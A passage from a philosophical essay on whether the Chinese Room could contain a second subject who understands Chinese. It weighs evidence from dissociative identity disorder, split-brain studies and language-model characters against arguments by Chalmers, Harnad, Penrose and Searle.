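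Some of the words that required a "no" were the other identity's answers, such as its favourite food. People are slower to reject a word that means something to them, so if the amnesia were real, the patients should have rejected these words as quickly as irrelevant ones. But they took 487 milliseconds on average to reject the other identity's words, compared with 491 for their own identity's words and 462 for irrelevant ones. In contrast, 27 healthy women, who had no other identity, were no slower to reject the words that took the place of the other identity's answers than to reject irrelevant ones. Yet when rating the words for personal relevance, the patients had scored the other identity's words much lower than their own, and not significantly higher than the irrelevant ones.

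Nine patients is a small sample, and the difference between their own words and irrelevant words, which should have been the easiest to detect, was not statistically significant in this group. The result would be weak evidence by itself, but Marsh, Dorahy and colleagues (2021), in *Inter-identity amnesia for neutral episodic self-referential and autobiographical memory*, found memories passing between identities with a different method. They read a patient a short story about being at home and shopping for clothes online, then, after she had switched identity, another about feeding ducks in a park. She repeated each sentence in the first person, as if it had happened to her. About 45 minutes after the stories, the first identity told the researchers everything she could remember, then looked at sentences on a screen and said which she recognised.

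| Group | Recalled from the other story | Recognised from the other story |
|---|---|---|
| 12 patients | 8% | 35% |
| 14 actors pretending to have the disorder | 0% | 1% |
| 21 people who never heard the other story | 0% | 2% |
| 20 people who heard both stories | 56% | 88% |

The actors had a reason to try hard, since the most convincing would win a $50 shopping voucher. If the patients had been feigning amnesia as the actors did, or had never taken in the story they heard in their other identity, they should have recognised almost none of it. They recognised about a third of it, compared with two thirds of the story they heard in the identity that took the test. Marsh and colleagues conclude that the amnesia may be more a perceived than an actual impairment of memory. Still, a gap that large suggests that something was interfering with their recognition of the other story.

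Recent brain-imaging studies of dissociative identity disorder suggest that avoidance might separate the operator from the second subject. *Inter-identity amnesia in dissociative identity disorder resolved* (2024) compared 14 patients with 16 simulators and 16 healthy people. Participants responded as quickly to trauma-related words from the other identity's past as to words from the tested identity's own. The patients showed more activity in frontal and parietal regions, which the researchers interpret as increased cognitive control. They propose replacing the term "inter-identity amnesia" with "inter-identity avoidance".

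Strouza, Lawrence and colleagues (2025) reached a similar view in *Overt and covert processing of self-relevance information in dissociative identity disorder*. They scanned 56 people, 14 of whom had the disorder, while the participants judged either whether words were relevant to them or whether the words contained a capital letter. Patients responded more slowly than either comparison group, which the researchers take as support for avoidance. The reaction times are hard to interpret, though, because the researchers treat *fast* responses as a sign of avoidance in the method section but count slow ones in its favour in the conclusions. The brain activity is better evidence, but it also shows only that patients process these words differently, and avoidance is one explanation.

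A patient must have some access to a memory to avoid it. Marco, by contrast, would have no reason to hesitate over the Chinese word for his own favourite food if the researchers showed it to him among other Chinese words he had handled equally often. Despite their sincere reports, the patients therefore seem better integrated than Marco and Polo would be.

Block needs to show only that someone's honest denial can be a poor guide to what is in her head, and the experiments support this. But they suggest that a patient may simply know more than she realises, which is how Rapaport describes the operator. They give little support to Cole's view that the knowledge belongs to somebody else.

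### One subject or two in a split brain

Surgeons have produced a more literal division in a few people with severe epilepsy. To control the seizures, they cut the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 250 million nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. In most people the left half controls speech and the right hand, while the right half controls the left hand. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) describes a typical result. If a patient with closed eyes feels a comb in his left hand, he can't say what it is, but if someone tells him to use it, he runs it through his hair.

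Some philosophers have found split-brain cases as troubling for the idea of a person as anything in the Chinese Room. In a 1971 passage quoted in *Phenomenal disunities in the split brain*, Thomas Nagel wrote that these cases create difficulties for the idea of "a single subject of experience and action". The speaking half of the brain seems to be related to the silent half much as Marco is to Polo, since it can honestly deny knowing something that guides the hand the silent half controls.

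Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017) challenged this picture in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness*. In extensive tests, they showed two patients items on the left or right of their field of view, so that each item went to the opposite half of the brain. As earlier researchers had found, the patients couldn't compare an item on the left with one on the right. But they could report that an item had appeared on either side, where it was, how it was tilted and, well above chance, what it was. It made no difference whether they answered with the left hand, the right hand or in words, even when they were confident they had seen the item. The researchers concluded that the surgery divides perception but does not create two conscious perceivers.

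Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that two minds could produce the same results if they had learned to signal to each other, which is called cross-cueing. The patients had lived with divided brains for many years, and one half might pick up where the other had seen something from a tiny movement of the eyes or face. In an older experiment, a patient known as LB could name any number from 2 to 9 flashed to his silent right half, but he took longer for larger numbers. He said he counted silently until one of them "stood out". Rough information about location might also cross through deeper parts of the brain that surgeons leave intact, and for simple pointing, either half may be able to control either hand.

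Another patient, JW, once saw the word "hot" with one half of his brain and "dog" with the other. He drew a dog on top of a fire, not a hot dog. His drawing included both words, but nothing had combined them into the idea they express together. Volz and colleagues add that split-brain patients searched a display about twice as fast when researchers divided it between the two sides, while people with intact brains searched no faster. They think the best explanation is a separate stream of consciousness in the right half.

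If the two halves are cross-cueing, they are communicating as Marco and Polo might after Marco's Chinese lessons. They would behave like one person in most situations without being one. Behaviour that looks unified is therefore weaker evidence of integration than it first appears, and a test can show how many subjects there are only if it rules out signals between the halves.

In 2020 members of both camps, including de Haan, Corballis, Yair Pinto and Lukas Volz, published a joint review, *Split-Brain*. They agree that there isn't enough evidence to decide whether all the experiences in a divided brain belong to one subject or whether it contains more than one first-person perspective. There may be two agents who synchronise what they do, or one who receives a poorly integrated stream of information, like someone watching a film whose sound and picture don't match. The review also allows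 for an answer in between.

Later research has moved the evidence towards two minds but has not ended the disagreement. At a symposium in March 2026, whose abstracts appear in the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes*, Michael Miller described a new group of patients in Bielefeld, Germany. Some of those whose surgery had completely cut the corpus callosum performed a version of Pinto's task while a camera tracked their eyes, which makes one kind of cross-cueing easier to detect. Miller found no sign of unified control. At the same symposium Edward de Haan, one of the 2017 researchers, defended the opposite interpretation, though more cautiously than before. His abstract says that the surgery "does not necessarily create" two conscious agents, whereas the 2017 abstract said that it "does not create" two conscious perceivers.

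One of the German patients still had about a centimetre of the bundle, because a congested artery had forced the surgeon to stop early. Miller's team expected him to show many of the usual effects, but Fernandez reports that he showed none, and six years after the operation his brain activity looked fully synchronised. Perhaps the brain had rerouted its signals through the remaining fibres. A narrow connection can apparently be enough for thorough integration if it carries the right information. Marco and Polo share far more tissue than this patient's hemispheres do, but that doesn't make them better integrated.

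Integrated information theory measures integration differently, however. Christof Koch told the symposium that it ties each mind to a physical substrate whose parts have the greatest causal power over one another. The theory predicts that as a surgeon cuts through the bundle, one mind will suddenly become two when the connection falls below a certain level. If this is right, Marco's brain would have one substrate and one mind because his hemispheres are intact, however little Polo's beliefs had to do with Marco's. Cole's test requires a view closer to functionalism.

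Some philosophers also question whether the flow of information is the right way to count subjects. They hold that a split-brain patient's experiences are all parts of one consciousness even though he cannot bring them together in speech or action. If information can fail to flow within a single consciousness, a lack of integration between Marco and Polo makes it reasonable to count two subjects but doesn't prove that there are two.

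### Where the comparison with patients fails

Both kinds of patient begin with one human brain and one mind, and the dispute is over whether an illness or an operation has divided that mind. In Polo's case, the question is whether he exists at all. Evidence about patients can therefore help us decide how to count minds in one head, but not whether following rules produces a mind.

Neither hemisphere implements the other, and none of a patient's identities implements another. If a stroke disabled the left hemisphere, the right would still have its own neurons, whereas Polo has only the neurons that Marco uses to follow the rules.

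This one-way dependence is why some people find Polo harder to believe in than a second mind in a split brain. But it also removes a difficulty that researchers face with split-brain patients. The hemispheres once shared everything, and fibres deep in the brain still connect them, so an experimenter can always wonder whether some information has crossed. With Marco and Polo, one could settle this by reading the rules. If no rule makes an answer depend on what Marco believes, and Marco never works out what the symbols mean, then neither has access to the other's beliefs.

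### Characters that a language model produces

The Stanford Encyclopedia gives video game characters and generative AIs such as ChatGPT as familiar models of virtual agents. A language model writes by repeatedly predicting how a text continues, and it takes account of the conversation so far at each step, so a character who mentions a sister early on can refer to her again an hour later. Another user may be talking to the same model at the same moment, but nothing said in one conversation can influence the other unless a memory feature links them. By the test of integration, we should therefore count characters by the conversation and not by the model. Which computers do the processing matters even less. According to the forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch claims that no plausible theory of personal identity makes such a character persist through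 a conversation. The post accepts that the character would not persist on a physical theory, because different machines in different data centres do the processing, but it replies that other theories are plausible too. Cole's change of operator suggests the same reply, since a new machine that continues from the same text is like a new man who picks up his predecessor's notes.

Integration is a less useful test when one conversation contains two characters. Suppose a user asks for a story in which a detective questions a suspect, and the model writes out the suspect's private thoughts as well as her answers. The model then produces the detective's next question from a text that includes those thoughts. The detective seems not to know them only because the model has written him that way, and it could mistakenly have him act on something that nobody told him. This could not happen in Cole's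 room with two languages, because no rule connects the Chinese file with the Korean one.

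## Whether the second mind is real or only an interpretation

Integration helps us count minds that already exist. Similarly, the conclusion of Cole's argument from two languages is only that *if* someone understands the Chinese questions, that person isn't the operator. A sceptic can accept both points and still believe that nobody understands the questions and that people who read the slips only imagine the Chinese speaker. Defenders of a second subject have tried to show that this speaker is real, either by appealing to her answers or by starting with the brain of an actual Chinese speaker.

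### The answers as evidence

Suppose a visitor has corresponded with the room for a year. In March she mentions that her dog is ill, and a reply in May includes a question about how the dog is. Other replies contain puns, sulky remarks when she forgets to write, and firm opinions about food. The operator's own views don't explain any of this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole holds that whoever understood the Chinese would have beliefs and desires "bestowed by the program and its database".

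Cole's description of the conversation suggests an inference to the best explanation, in which we accept a hypothesis because it accounts for the evidence better than its rivals. If a pen friend asked after a sick dog, we would suppose that she had understood and remembered the letter that mentioned it. The same hypothesis would explain the letters from the room.

This inference needs the premise that no rival hypothesis explains the letters equally well, and the rule book provides an obvious one. Searle makes a similar point about a robot that behaves just like a human being, agreeing that it would be "rational and indeed irresistible" to credit it with a mind as long as we knew nothing more about it. But if we then found a man inside, matching meaningless symbols from the robot's sensors with other meaningless symbols that drive its motors, Searle says we would regard the robot as "an ingenious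 mechanical dummy", because we could account for its behaviour without attributing a mind to it. Similarly, anyone patient enough could trace the question about the dog to particular rules and notes.

Tracing the steps doesn't usually rule out a mind, though. A neuroscientist could in principle trace a Chinese woman's question about a dog to the firing of her neurons, and she would still have asked it because she remembered the dog was ill. Searle thinks the robot's case is relevantly different. He says we credit apes and dogs with minds partly because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and partly because they are made of similar stuff to us. Only the first reason applies to the robot.

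Once the operator has memorised the rules, the system passes Searle's second test, because the Chinese answers then come entirely from a living human brain, which is the right material. Searle would have to object that the neurons are doing the wrong things, because they are producing an English speaker's thoughts about rules. That may be true, but the objection no longer depends on what the system is made of.

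Another rival hypothesis is that the understanding belongs to the programmers. Searle writes that a computer's apparent intentionality exists only in the minds of its programmers and users. A phrase book can supply a polite request for the bill because its author knew Chinese, and nobody thinks the book knows Chinese. The programmers' knowledge could likewise explain why the room makes a sensible remark about a famous poem. It explains the question about the dog less well, because the programmers had never heard of the dog. They wrote rules for storing such news and using it later. Their understanding of Chinese explains how the system came to have these abilities, much as a teacher's knowledge helps explain a pupil's, but it doesn't show whether the system produces any understanding of its own.

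The inference is most persuasive to people who already think that storing news, connecting it with other beliefs and acting on it amounts to understanding. For anyone who thinks all this could happen without understanding, the rules explain the letters just as well. Searle takes this view in reply to the objection that we know other people's minds only by their behaviour. He says he is asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, rather than how we know that they do. Cole's inference therefore needs an account of how processing that gives rise to an understander differs from processing that doesn't, which the letters can't provide, however many there are.

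### From a brain to a single operator

Chalmers, in *The Conscious Mind* (1996), offers an argument that doesn't depend on how well the room writes. He recasts the dispute as one about conscious experience, which he thinks is at the root of Searle's example. He begins with a Chinese speaker looking at a juicy red apple, and changes her brain by small steps into something like the Chinese Room:

1. Tiny operators, whom Chalmers calls demons, replace her neurons one at a time. Each receives signals from the neighbouring cells, calculates what the missing neuron would have done, and sends out the same signals.
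2. The replacements continue until billions of operators fill the skull. If they wouldn't fit, they can work outside it by radio.
3. Neighbouring operators combine their jobs. One operator now does the work of two, keeping a slip of paper at each location to record the state of the neuron that was once there.
4. Eventually a single operator is left, who dashes around the skull updating billions of slips.

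Suppose neuron P fires whenever neuron Q has just fired. When each neuron has its own operator, the one at Q signals to the one at P. When one operator takes over both jobs, he reads "firing" on Q's slip and writes "firing" on P's. Q's state still determines P's next state, now through the operator's reading and writing. Chalmers concludes that the pattern of causes in the original brain survives every step. He calls the last operator "a kind of causal facilitator" and says that a simple look-up table could do the operator's job.

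Patrick Hayes denied that a person following rules is implementing a program, and he would object to including the operator in these causes. But the operators who replace single neurons also follow rules, so Hayes would have to object at the first step of the series.

Chalmers needs the principle of organisational invariance to conclude that the final system sees red and understands Chinese. Under this principle, any two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same kind of conscious experience. Chalmers uses "functional organisation" to mean how many parts a system has, what states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the others and on signals from outside. It does not matter whether the parts are neurons, operators or slips of paper.

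Chalmers has two arguments for this principle. Both concern qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of the apple. If the final system had no experience, the Chinese speaker's experience must have disappeared somewhere along the series. It is hard to believe that it would vanish all at once when an operator replaced one neuron among billions. If it faded instead, there would be a stage at which she saw only the faintest pink. But she would still say that the apple was bright red, and would not correct herself, because every operator sends the signals that the neuron it replaced would have sent. Chalmers finds it implausible that someone whose thinking was otherwise in order could be so wrong about her own experience.

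In the second argument, the Chinese speaker keeps one of her neural circuits and also has a backup run by operators, with a switch between the two. If the circuits produced different experiences, flicking the switch back and forth would change the colour she experiences when she looks at the apple. She could never notice the change, because the switch leaves her functional organisation the same. Chalmers calls these changing experiences "dancing qualia" and thinks it much more plausible that her experience would stay constant.

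The series also works only if an operator could write down the brain's relevant organisation as a finite number of parts, each with a finite number of states. Some might object that neurons vary continuously, but Chalmers answers that biological noise makes extreme precision useless to a brain. If the slips record each state more finely than the noise allows the brain to control it, the simulation may sometimes behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original might have behaved with slightly different noise.

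Searle would reject the premise about organisation. He had already written in his 1980 paper that what matters about the brain is the actual properties of its synapses' firings, not the "formal shadow" they cast. He could say that the Chinese speaker's experience fades as the operators take over, but he would then have to accept that she could sincerely describe a bright red apple while seeing almost nothing.

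That is a real difficulty, but her description of the apple can't settle the matter. Chalmers stipulates that every replacement preserves her functional organisation, so she would go on saying "bright red" whether or not her experience had faded. Likewise, the operator's report that he knows no Chinese couldn't settle whether somebody else did. Chalmers relies on the idea that she is unlikely to be so mistaken about her own experience, just as Harnad relied on the implausibility of a second mind when he defended Searle. Readers have to judge which is less plausible, and someone who thinks biology is essential to experience may reasonably accept that she is mistaken.

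Chalmers's series is more persuasive about who would have the experience, if anyone did. When billions of tiny operators fill the skull, nobody would say that one of them sees the apple, because each knows only about a few neighbours. Combining two operators' jobs gives the remaining operator more work but doesn't make him see the apple, and neither does any later combination. Chalmers says that attributing the system's experiences to the last operator would be "a serious confusion of levels".

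Chalmers answers the memorisation objection by continuing the series. The last operator, who has an enormous extra memory, gradually memorises the slips and the rules until he is the only thing left in the skull. Chalmers expects the Chinese speaker's experience to stay constant and separate from the operator's, because that experience depends on the relations among billions of locations in the extra memory, and the operator still only passes on their effects.

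The argument covers only programs that copy a brain neuron by neuron, so it does not support the case for the Yale story programs. Searle had said he was surprised that anyone in AI would rely on such detailed biology, since the appeal of strong AI was that we could understand the mind without studying the brain. Chalmers calls the brain program "the thin end of the wedge". Searle claims that no program is enough by itself, so a single exception would refute him. Chalmers leaves open which other programs might suffice.

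Chalmers's Chinese speaker was an ordinary person when the series of replacements began, with real memories and a lifetime of seeing apples, whereas programmers invented the village of Cole's elderly woman. If organisational invariance is true, the Chinese speaker's case is a good reason to believe in a second subject, but a weaker reason to believe in one whom programmers made up.

### Squiggles, subsystems and stomachs

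Some early critics proposed that the man who memorises the rules has separate English and Chinese subsystems. Searle replied that the two are not even remotely alike. The English subsystem, he said, knows that the stories are about restaurants and that someone is asking it questions, and it answers by drawing inferences from the story, while the Chinese subsystem knows only which squiggle follows which.

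But it is the operator who knows which squiggle follows which. A second subject, if there is one, need not know this, just as a native speaker of Chinese does not know which of her neurons fires after which, and would not recognise a list of the firings as a description of her own thoughts. Searle attributes to the subsystem what the operator knows while working on the Chinese symbols, which is correct only if there is no second subject.

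The same difficulty affects his remark that the Chinese subsystem is merely part of the English one. On Chalmers's account, the Chinese experiences depend on how the memorised states affect one another, and this pattern is not part of the organisation that makes the operator an English speaker. The operator could forget all his English poetry without changing the pattern, or change it a great deal by swapping two memorised symbols.

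Searle also objects that his critics beg the question. As far as he can see, they posit a subsystem that understands Chinese only because the man has a program and can pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to convince people by conversation that it is human. But one of the points in dispute is whether passing that test is enough for understanding. Searle thinks his example shows that two systems can both pass while only one understands.

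This complaint is fair against anyone who infers from the good answers that someone must understand Chinese. It doesn't affect those who say only that Searle has failed to rule out a second subject. It also doesn't affect Chalmers, who argues from what happens inside the system and would not be satisfied by an enormous list of ready-made answers, however many judges it fooled. Searle's complaint also relies on an inference his critics dispute, that if the man doesn't understand Chinese, nothing inside him does. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that Maudlin thought Searle had not adequately answered the criticism.

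Searle's last argument is that a second subject in the man would allow for many more. At some level of description, he says, his stomach processes information and runs any number of programs. If input, output and a program in between are enough for understanding, then his stomach, heart and liver may all understand something. Searle rejects the answer that the Chinese symbols carry information and food doesn't. For the man, he says, neither carries any, and outside observers could treat the stomach's input and output as information too if they wished. He also says a science of the mind has to be able to distinguish minds from livers. He quotes John McCarthy's statement that "machines as simple as thermostats can be said to have beliefs", and argues that if McCarthy were right, strong AI could never explain what makes a mind different.

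Searle later extended this reasoning from organs to furniture and buildings. In a discussion with colleagues, Hayes cites him as claiming in 1990 that the wall behind his desk is a computer. If an observer can find any program in any object, then running a program doesn't distinguish one object from another, so it can't explain anything.

Chalmers answers with a stricter account of running a program. For a stomach to run the program in his series, it would need a separate part for each of the Chinese speaker's neurons, and each part would have to change in response to the others as the program requires. An observer can't make this true by describing the stomach cleverly. The stomach does run some programs, but strong AI claims only that running the right ones produces a mind.

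This rules out the stomach, but defenders of a second subject must still say which programs are the right ones. Chalmers can point to an exact copy of a human brain. Anyone who posits a second subject based on a conversational program has to explain what that program has that a thermostat's wiring lacks. The usual answers, such as integrated beliefs, memories and aims, come in degrees, so there may be programs for which no one can say whether they would produce a mind. Searle would count this against strong AI, though biologists have similar trouble deciding whether simple animals have minds.

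### Recipes and cakes

In 1984 Searle restated his case. He argued that programs are purely syntactic, that minds have semantics, and that syntax is not enough for semantics, and he concluded that implementing a program is not enough for a mind. If he is right, this rules out a second subject, whatever the operator notices.

Chalmers parodies Searle's argument with cakes. Recipes are syntactic, syntax is not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so implementing a recipe is not enough to make a cake. The mistake is to confuse the recipe, a text, with the cake, a physical thing with properties no text has. Likewise, a program that isn't running understands nothing, but a running program is a physical process, and Chalmers holds that its causes and effects could give rise to a mind.

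Chalmers's parody exposes a gap in the argument as stated. It helps less with the underlying question of whether running a program is enough for a mind, because recipes specify ingredients, while programs don't specify any material. A cake is crumbly partly because of the flour, and a cook who carried out every step with wet sand would not produce a cake. Searle had already allowed in 1980 that a running program has causal powers, but he said that the only ones it has because of its form are powers to produce the next stage of the program. To show that these powers are enough for a mind, Chalmers has to return to organisational invariance.

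### Simulated fires

In the discussion by Hayes and colleagues, Harnad grants that if a program were good enough to be someone's pen friend for years, people could consistently interpret its output as one side of a conversation, which they can't do with stones or thermostats. But he thinks a "virtual mind" is only a system of symbols that people can interpret *as if* it had a mind. In his view, those who believe in it have read their own interpretation into the symbols and then forgotten where it came from. He calls this getting lost in a "hermeneutic hall of mirrors" (hermeneutics is the study of interpretation).

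Harnad says that the virtual system will never contradict our interpretation of it, because we are considering only systems whose symbols fit that interpretation. For example, if you ask the room whether it understands Chinese, it will say that it does, and if you express doubt, it may respond as if offended.

He compares the Chinese speaker to a simulated fire. He argues that if there is no difference between really understanding and being interpretable as understanding, we may as well give up the difference between real fires and simulated ones. *Harnad responds*, a reply to the computer scientist Michael Dyer, extends the comparison to planetary systems, fluids, electrons, furnaces, planes and cells. Computers can simulate all of them, but the simulations contain no motion, liquidity, charge, heat, flight or life. Harnad sees no reason why thought should be the exception.

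Dyer's side could reply that thought, unlike heat, is unobservable, so nobody can check whether a simulation has it. Harnad answers that quarks are unobservable too, but that doesn't make simulated quarks real. He then imagines Searle simulating the planets by hand. The symbols would describe Mars moving round the sun, but nothing in the room would be orbiting. He asks why a simulated mind should be treated differently.

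Chalmers proposes that a simulation of something is a real instance of it when being that thing depends only on functional organisation. A hurricane must have a certain speed, shape and composition, so billiard balls that slowly went through the same pattern of interactions would not be a hurricane. Digestion requires particular chemistry, so metal pieces that copied its steps would not digest anything. But a simulation of a causal loop, in which one part affects another that affects the first, contains a real causal loop.

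Hayes asks Harnad whether it is a fantasy to say that his Macintosh is running Word. Nobody thinks that a word processor on a computer is an imitation of a real one. Harnad also says that a person who works through a calculation with pencil and paper may be implementing the same program as a calculator. His list of fires, fluids and planes therefore leaves out things for which doing the steps is enough. He selected properties that depend on matter and energy, and these don't rule out properties that depend on organisation alone.

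The examples on the other side don't prove that simulated understanding is real understanding. A simulated calculation is a real calculation because calculating consists of going through certain steps, but whether understanding does too is the question in dispute. Both comparisons illustrate what someone believes about the mind but provide little evidence for it. On Chalmers's test, the second subject is real if understanding, or the experience of understanding, depends only on organisation. If it depends on some further fact about brains, as heat depends on moving molecules, then Harnad is right that there is no second subject.

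### Meaning and contact with things

Harnad also argues that the symbols in the room are "ungrounded", because they get their meaning only from the people who interpret them. In his view, for a symbol to mean *hamburger* to the system itself, the system would need to be able to pick out and handle hamburgers using what its own sensors receive. He wants a "Total Turing Test", which would require a candidate to be indistinguishable from a person both in conversation and in what it does with objects.

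When a system tempts us to read meaning into its symbols, Harnad suggests translating them into a code we don't know. We would then see only squiggles and squoggles, as the operator does. He would have us restore the symbols' meanings only to the extent that the system connects them with the right objects. If a squiggle reliably came up when a hamburger was in front of the camera, and led the robot to pick the hamburger up, we would have a reason to read it as a word for hamburgers even if nobody had told us it was one.

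Searle doesn't think this would help. In his version of the robot, the operator sits inside and receives more Chinese symbols, some of which come from a television camera, and sends out others that move the robot's legs. The operator knows neither fact and only follows rules about shapes, so Searle concludes that he still has none of the relevant mental states and that the robot has none either. A defender of a second subject can resist the step from operator to robot in the same way as in the original room. The operator's ignorance of the camera shows that he doesn't see through it, but leaves open whether the robot does.

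Harnad thinks that grounded systems are immune to Searle's argument because they include physical sensors as well as rules. A camera works only when light strikes its sensor, and no manipulation of symbols can replace that. Even after the operator has memorised everything he can, part of the system is still outside him, so he can no longer claim to be the whole of it. Harnad acknowledges that this reply gives up the thesis that having a mind is nothing more than implementing the right program.

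Harnad's position is therefore less hostile to second subjects than it first appears. In his reply to Dyer, he says that a real robot able to pass the Total Turing Test would have a real mind. Suppose such a robot existed, and Searle's operator took over its symbol manipulation. If the robot could still do everything it did before, Harnad would seem to be committed to a mind other than the operator's that understood Chinese. He objects to a second subject made up entirely of symbols, but has no evident reason to object to one that also has eyes and hands.

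The demand for grounding is a serious difficulty for the elderly correspondent in the original room. When she says that she had noodles for breakfast, no actual noodles or breakfast have ever affected her answer. Chalmers's version of the room exchanges signals with a robot body, so his Chinese speaker's word for apple is causally linked to real apples. If symbols need such links to have meaning, his speaker has them and the correspondent doesn't, unless the programmers' experience of noodles can count as hers.

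Chalmers would still not regard this as settling the matter. He says that replies about a system's links with its surroundings may explain what its symbols are *about*, but do not make it more plausible that anything is conscious. A thermometer's reading depends on the temperature of the room, for example, but nobody thinks the thermometer feels warm. Grounding could be necessary for a second subject who understands words for ordinary things, but Harnad admits that his belief that the successful robot would have a mind also rests on trust.

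### An understanding that the operator never notices

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose objects to the idea that the second subject could be completely separate from the person running the program. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a 2002 article in which he enlarges Searle's gym to the size of India, with India's inhabitants doing the processing. He finds it very implausible that a person's work in carrying out a program could be accompanied by "some kind of disembodied 'understanding'" that "does not impinge in any way upon his own consciousness".

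Calling a second subject "disembodied" isn't quite fair, because it would depend on physical processes in paper, people or a brain, and would stop when they stopped. It would lack a body of its own, but it would use the operator's brain in the memorised version and have arms and legs in the robot version.

Penrose's remark about consciousness is more interesting, because most people expect to have some access to whatever they bring about by conscious effort. They usually do, as when someone does a sum in her head and learns the answer. The operator is aware of everything he does, since he sees every symbol and remembers every rule. But he doesn't understand what the whole performance means, and consciously carrying out the parts doesn't guarantee that he will.

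Penrose's example, which enlarges the room to the size of India, helps his case by making it harder to believe that anything there understands Chinese, since the people are so far apart and have so little to do with one another. But it also hurts his case by making it easier to accept that a mind could understand Chinese without the inhabitants noticing. A farmer who passes on one symbol an hour would have no more reason to expect the conversation to enter his mind than a postman has to expect to feel the emotions in the letters he delivers.

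Penrose has a separate reason for denying that computation could produce consciousness. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system capable of a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some true sentence unproved. Penrose argues that humans can see that this sentence is true, so human thought must go beyond what any such system can do. Chalmers replies that we can see only that if the system is consistent, the sentence is true. A system that reproduced everything a human brain could say would be so complicated that we might well be unable to tell whether it was consistent.

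If Penrose were right about Gödel, humans would have mathematical abilities that no program could reproduce, so a visitor who knew enough mathematics might in principle be able to tell the room from a human. Searle assumes that nobody could. Penrose's argument would therefore show that the room can't exist as Searle describes it, but it wouldn't show that a room which answered perfectly would contain no second subject.

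### Arithmetic in disguise

Harnad asked Hayes whether, when someone does mathematics by rote without understanding it, a virtual mind in that person understands it. In 2005 the psychologist Christian Kaernbach tried something similar with real people. He had them learn the arithmetic of a finite field, with letters in place of the numbers. A finite field is a limited set of numbers in which adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing (except by zero) always gives another number in the set.

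An invented example with five numbers shows how such a disguise works. The table gives the result of combining the letter at the start of a row with the letter at the top of a column:

| | B | F | K | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B** | F | K | T | B | M |
| **F** | K | T | M | F | B |
| **K** | T | M | B | K | F |
| **M** | B | F | K | M | T |
| **T** | M | B | F | T | K |

Someone could learn all 25 entries in the table and answer "F" to "K, T" without suspecting that numbers were involved. M stands for 0, F for 1, T for 2, B for 3 and K for 4, and the table shows addition on a clock face with five hours. Adding 4 and 2 gives 6, which is one hour past the top, so the answer is 1. The letters and rules are syntax, and the numbers are what they mean.

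Kaernbach's participants first worked from a table and eventually memorized the rules, much as Searle's operator does when he leaves the room. They mastered the task, but those who had not been told about the numbers didn't report knowing what the letters meant, which so far agrees with Searle.

To test the virtual mind reply, Kaernbach compared these participants' reaction times on different problems with those of a control group who knew about the arithmetic. If the uninformed group had some hidden grasp of the numbers, the same problems might be easy or hard for both groups. The two groups' reaction times were highly correlated, but Kaernbach traced the correlation to memory load and response priming, in which something a person has just seen prepares her to give a particular answer. He found no evidence of hidden knowledge of the arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the result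 as negative for the virtual mind reply.

The table above shows how such a correlation could arise without any arithmetic. Combining M with another letter always gives that other letter. Someone who knows that M is zero will solve these problems quickly, but so will someone who has never thought of zero, because there is only one thing to remember and the answer is already on the screen.

Kaernbach's result is evidence against the idea that a person who memorises rules gradually and unknowingly picks up their meaning. The idea is worth testing because Harnad had allowed, as a logical possibility, that memorising the symbols might give the operator himself an understanding of Chinese. The participants' reaction times could have revealed such a hidden understanding but showed no sign of it.

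A second subject, however, is supposed to be someone other than the participant. Those who believe in one expect the participant to have no explicit or tacit knowledge of the meaning, so they would predict that Kaernbach would find no tacit knowledge of the arithmetic. One subject's hesitations can reveal another's knowledge only if the two share it. The patients with dissociative identity disorder were slow to reject words that belonged to their other identity, which suggested that their identities were less separate than they seemed. If Kaernbach had found tacit knowledge, that would have been a reason to attribute it to the participants themselves.

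The task was also too simple to produce a second subject on anyone's theory, so finding none was to be expected. Even those who think that a program could understand Chinese don't think that a memorised table understands addition. A participant who looks up an entry in her memory is not going through the steps of adding, and nothing in the task corresponds to beliefs, memories or aims.

A better test would begin with a program that, according to the theory being tested, is rich enough to produce someone who understands. The experimenters would look for her understanding in the answers and in how the program arrived at them. They would ignore the operator's pauses, which may only reflect his fatigue, and measure her speed in program steps. They might tell the Chinese speaker that her favourite restaurant had burned down and then ask where she would like to have dinner. If the news changed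 her plans, her memories of the place and her related opinions, without any rule written for that occasion, the program would have at least the sort of integration that understanding seems to require.

The program could pass this test without changing Searle's mind, because he assumed from the start that its answers would be perfect. To change his mind, experimenters would need to know how understanding a sentence differs from merely hearing it in people, and whether that difference lies in organisation or in something about living tissue. Replacing a real person's neurons with devices that copied their signals would only partly help. If the replacement changed what she said about the apple, Chalmers would have to look for the relevant organisation at a finer level than those signals. If she still called it bright red, the result would not settle the disagreement, because Searle and Chalmers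 would both have expected it.

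## How these replies compare with the systems reply

Defenders of the systems reply and defenders of a second subject agree that the operator's ignorance doesn't settle whether anyone understands the Chinese questions. They disagree about who would understand the questions if the program were good enough. The table compares their answers with Rapaport's view that the operator himself understands Chinese without knowing it.

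| View | Who understands Chinese? | What happens to that subject when the operator memorises the rules? | What must its defenders still show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems reply | The whole system of operator, rules and paper | It ends up entirely inside the operator | That the system is still something other than the operator |
| Block's two systems | A Chinese-speaking system that the operator implements | It shares his body with an English-speaking system | That manipulating symbols can amount to thinking |
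| Virtual mind reply | A mind that exists because the program is running, identical with neither the operator nor the whole system | It survives, but now depends on his memory instead of on paper | That running a program can bring a mind into existence |
| Rapaport's view | The operator, and every other machine that carries out the program | He goes on understanding as before | That someone can understand a question without knowing what it is about |

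### Dennett and Searle on levels

In 1982 Searle reviewed *The Mind's I*, an anthology in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had reprinted and criticised his paper. Dennett responded in a letter to The New York Review of Books, which printed it with Searle's reply. They first discussed how his critics had misquoted him. Searle had found it implausible that a person and "bits of paper" could together understand Chinese, and his critics had five times quoted the phrase as "a few slips of paper". Dennett apologised, but he thought "bits of paper" also made the system sound too small. He suggested imagining a person together with the Library of Congress and its staff.

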